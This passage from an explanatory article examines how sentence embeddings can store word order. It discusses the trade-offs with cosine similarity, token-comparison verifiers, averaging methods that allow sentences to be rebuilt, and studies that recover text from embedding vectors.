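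The argument holds strictly only if the vector must be as close as possible to its parts. If it can be slightly farther away, it can also encode their order. Let s be the normalised sum of the parts and t a unit vector at right angles to both parts. The encoder could use √(1 − a²) s + a t for one order and √(1 − a²) s − a t for the other. The similarity between the two orders is then 1 − 2a², as in the earlier example, and the similarity to each part shrinks by a factor of √(1 − a²).

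| a | Similarity between the two orders | Similarity to each part, compared with the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.19 | 0.93 | 98% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 87% |
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 71% |

An embedding could store order in a form that a probe can detect while losing as little as 2% of its similarity to each part. Making the two orders look unrelated to a search engine would reduce that similarity by 29%. The trade-off comes from requiring cosine similarity to reflect the difference in order, rather than from storing that difference.

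The geometric argument therefore sets no limit on probes, because a probe can give a single direction as much weight as it needs, which the second assumption rules out. The argument also adds the vectors that the words have on their own, and that sum is the same in any order. A sum can still distinguish the two sentences if each word's vector is bound to its role, as in the sums that Zhang and McCoy found in embedding models.

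### Comparing tokens after the search

Ralev and colleagues suggest using the sentence vector to find candidates and a separate model, the verifier, to check their wording. They first select 100 candidates by cosine similarity. For each one, the verifier then builds a table of the cosine similarities between every query token and every candidate token.

With the toy vectors dog = (3, 0), bit = (3, 3) and man = (0, 3), comparing "dog bit man" (rows) with "man bit dog" (columns) gives this table:

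| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| **bit** | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| **man** | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

If "dog bit man" is compared with itself, the 1s run from top left to bottom right instead. The average of the table is 0.65 in both cases, so a verifier that uses only the average can't detect the change. MaxSim, a popular method, averages the highest value in each row. It gives both comparisons a perfect score of 1 because every word has an exact match somewhere in the other sentence. A verifier has to use the positions of the high values. Real token vectors depend on context, so the averages would differ slightly, but the weakness remains.

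In the experiments, MaxSim was the best verifier for improving search results when the encoder stayed frozen, but it scored altered sentences almost as high as identical ones. A small convolutional network and a small transformer, which both read the whole table, gave the altered sentences much lower scores. Training the transformer together with the encoder produced the largest and most reliable gains in search.

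This comparison covers only altered sentences, for which a lower score is always better. A verifier that rejected everything would get a perfect result, so the scores of paraphrases matter just as much. The improvement in search results makes it unlikely that the trained transformer did this. The 5,964 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the verifiers may do less well on other kinds of alterations.

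### Rebuilding the sentence from its vector

Recovering the whole sentence is a much stricter test of word order than detecting a swap. Specifying the order of 20 different words takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits, while labeling a sentence "intact" or "altered" takes one. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, so capacity is not the obstacle.

Very simple vectors can hold all of this information. In *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings* (2020), Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues joined three averages end to end, one over the words, one over pairs of neighbouring words, and one over runs of three words.

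Pairs of adjacent words hold most of the information about word order. In "dog bit man", the pairs are "dog bit" and "bit man". "Dog" never comes second in a pair, so it must be the first word, followed by "bit" and then "man". Lee and colleagues prove that the pairs determine the whole sentence if at most one word is repeated and that word occurs only twice. With more repetition, the pairs can be ambiguous. For example, the sequences a b a c a and a c a b a contain the same pairs. Runs of three words resolve most such cases.

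Each pair needs its own vector, and these vectors must not cancel out when averaged. Subtracting the first word's vector from the second's is not enough alone, because the middle terms cancel in the sum. For "dog bit man", (bit − dog) + (man − bit) equals man − dog, which no longer contains "bit". Lee and colleagues prevent this by applying a learned linear transformation to the difference and passing the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

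To rebuild a sentence, their program searches for the small set of words whose vectors add up to the first part. It then considers only pairs made from those words, and only runs of three made from those pairs, until it can put the sentence together. It exactly restored 97.9% of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences of up to 25 words, using a two-million-word vocabulary. An LSTM autoencoder trained on a million sentences restored none exactly, even though Lee and colleagues prove that an LSTM could in principle compute the same three averages.

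Such a vector would still have a high cosine similarity to its altered version. Swapping two neighbouring words well inside a sentence of 20 different words leaves the average of the words unchanged. It also leaves 16 of the 19 pairs intact, and 16 of the 18 runs of three keep the same vector because the method ignores order within a run. If the three parts have equal norms and the vectors of different pairs and runs are nearly at right angles, the overall similarity is about (1 + 16/19 + 16/18)/3, or 0.91. A vector that allows almost perfect reconstruction can therefore score about as high as the Berlin example.

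*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) also builds word order into the vector, but in a different way. It treats a sentence as a path through its word vectors and records features of the path, including the signed area it encloses. With the toy vectors, the path from dog to bit to man, closed by a straight line back to the start, forms a triangle with an area of 4.5. The path from man to bit to dog traces the same triangle in the opposite direction, so its area is −4.5. Distances between the resulting sentence vectors grow with the amount of shuffling. The method shows that cosine similarity's insensitivity to word order results from design choices, though these vectors are meant to capture wording rather than meaning.

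Turning an ordinary encoder's vectors back into sentences requires a trained decoder, which also relies on what it has learned about language. Kerscher and Eger ranked nine encoders by how often their decoder reproduced news sentences of up to 15 tokens exactly. InferSent came first, although it had scored only 56.6% on bigram shift in the tests by Perone and colleagues. Its vectors evidently contain much more information about word order than a probe for swapped words can detect.

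The plain average of word vectors ranked fifth and Sentence-BERT seventh, even though the decoder for the averaged vectors could only guess the word order. Among outputs with the correct words, however, Sentence-BERT had the second-highest share in the right order. Its vectors made the exact words hard to recover, and its decoder often produced something closer to a paraphrase.

This share of correctly ordered outputs had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with results on 14 downstream tasks, compared with 0.23 for the word-content probe. For bigram shift and two other probing tasks, even the weakest correlation with a downstream task was higher than 0.69. Earlier comparisons found a less consistent relation. The choice of encoders may again explain the difference, but nine encoders are too few to tell.

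A fair reconstruction test needs a bag of vectors as a control, to measure how much order the decoder can guess. It also needs shuffled sentences, whose order the decoder can't guess from knowing normal English. Failure to rebuild a sentence doesn't prove that the vector lacks its order, as Adi and colleagues showed with scrambled text.

Decoders have improved a great deal since then. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from an embedding model's vectors. Their program writes a first guess, encodes it with the same embedding model, compares the result with the target vector, and corrects the text, repeating this process several times. A single pass without correction did poorly.

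Such a method can use differences that look negligible in a similarity score because it repeatedly encodes its guesses. If a guess has the right words in the wrong order and scores 0.93 against the target, the program can still raise the score, because the right order would score 1. The decoder's knowledge of English also narrows the choice, so the 92% doesn't mean that the vector alone supplied all the information about word order.

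In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can hold. For each text, they adjusted the numbers in a vector directly, without an encoder, until a frozen language model could reproduce the text from it. The limit depended less on the number of tokens than on how hard the text was for the model to predict. An embedding model has to compute its vector in one pass and place similar texts near each other, so it may keep far less. But a lack of space in the vector doesn't explain its failure to keep word order.
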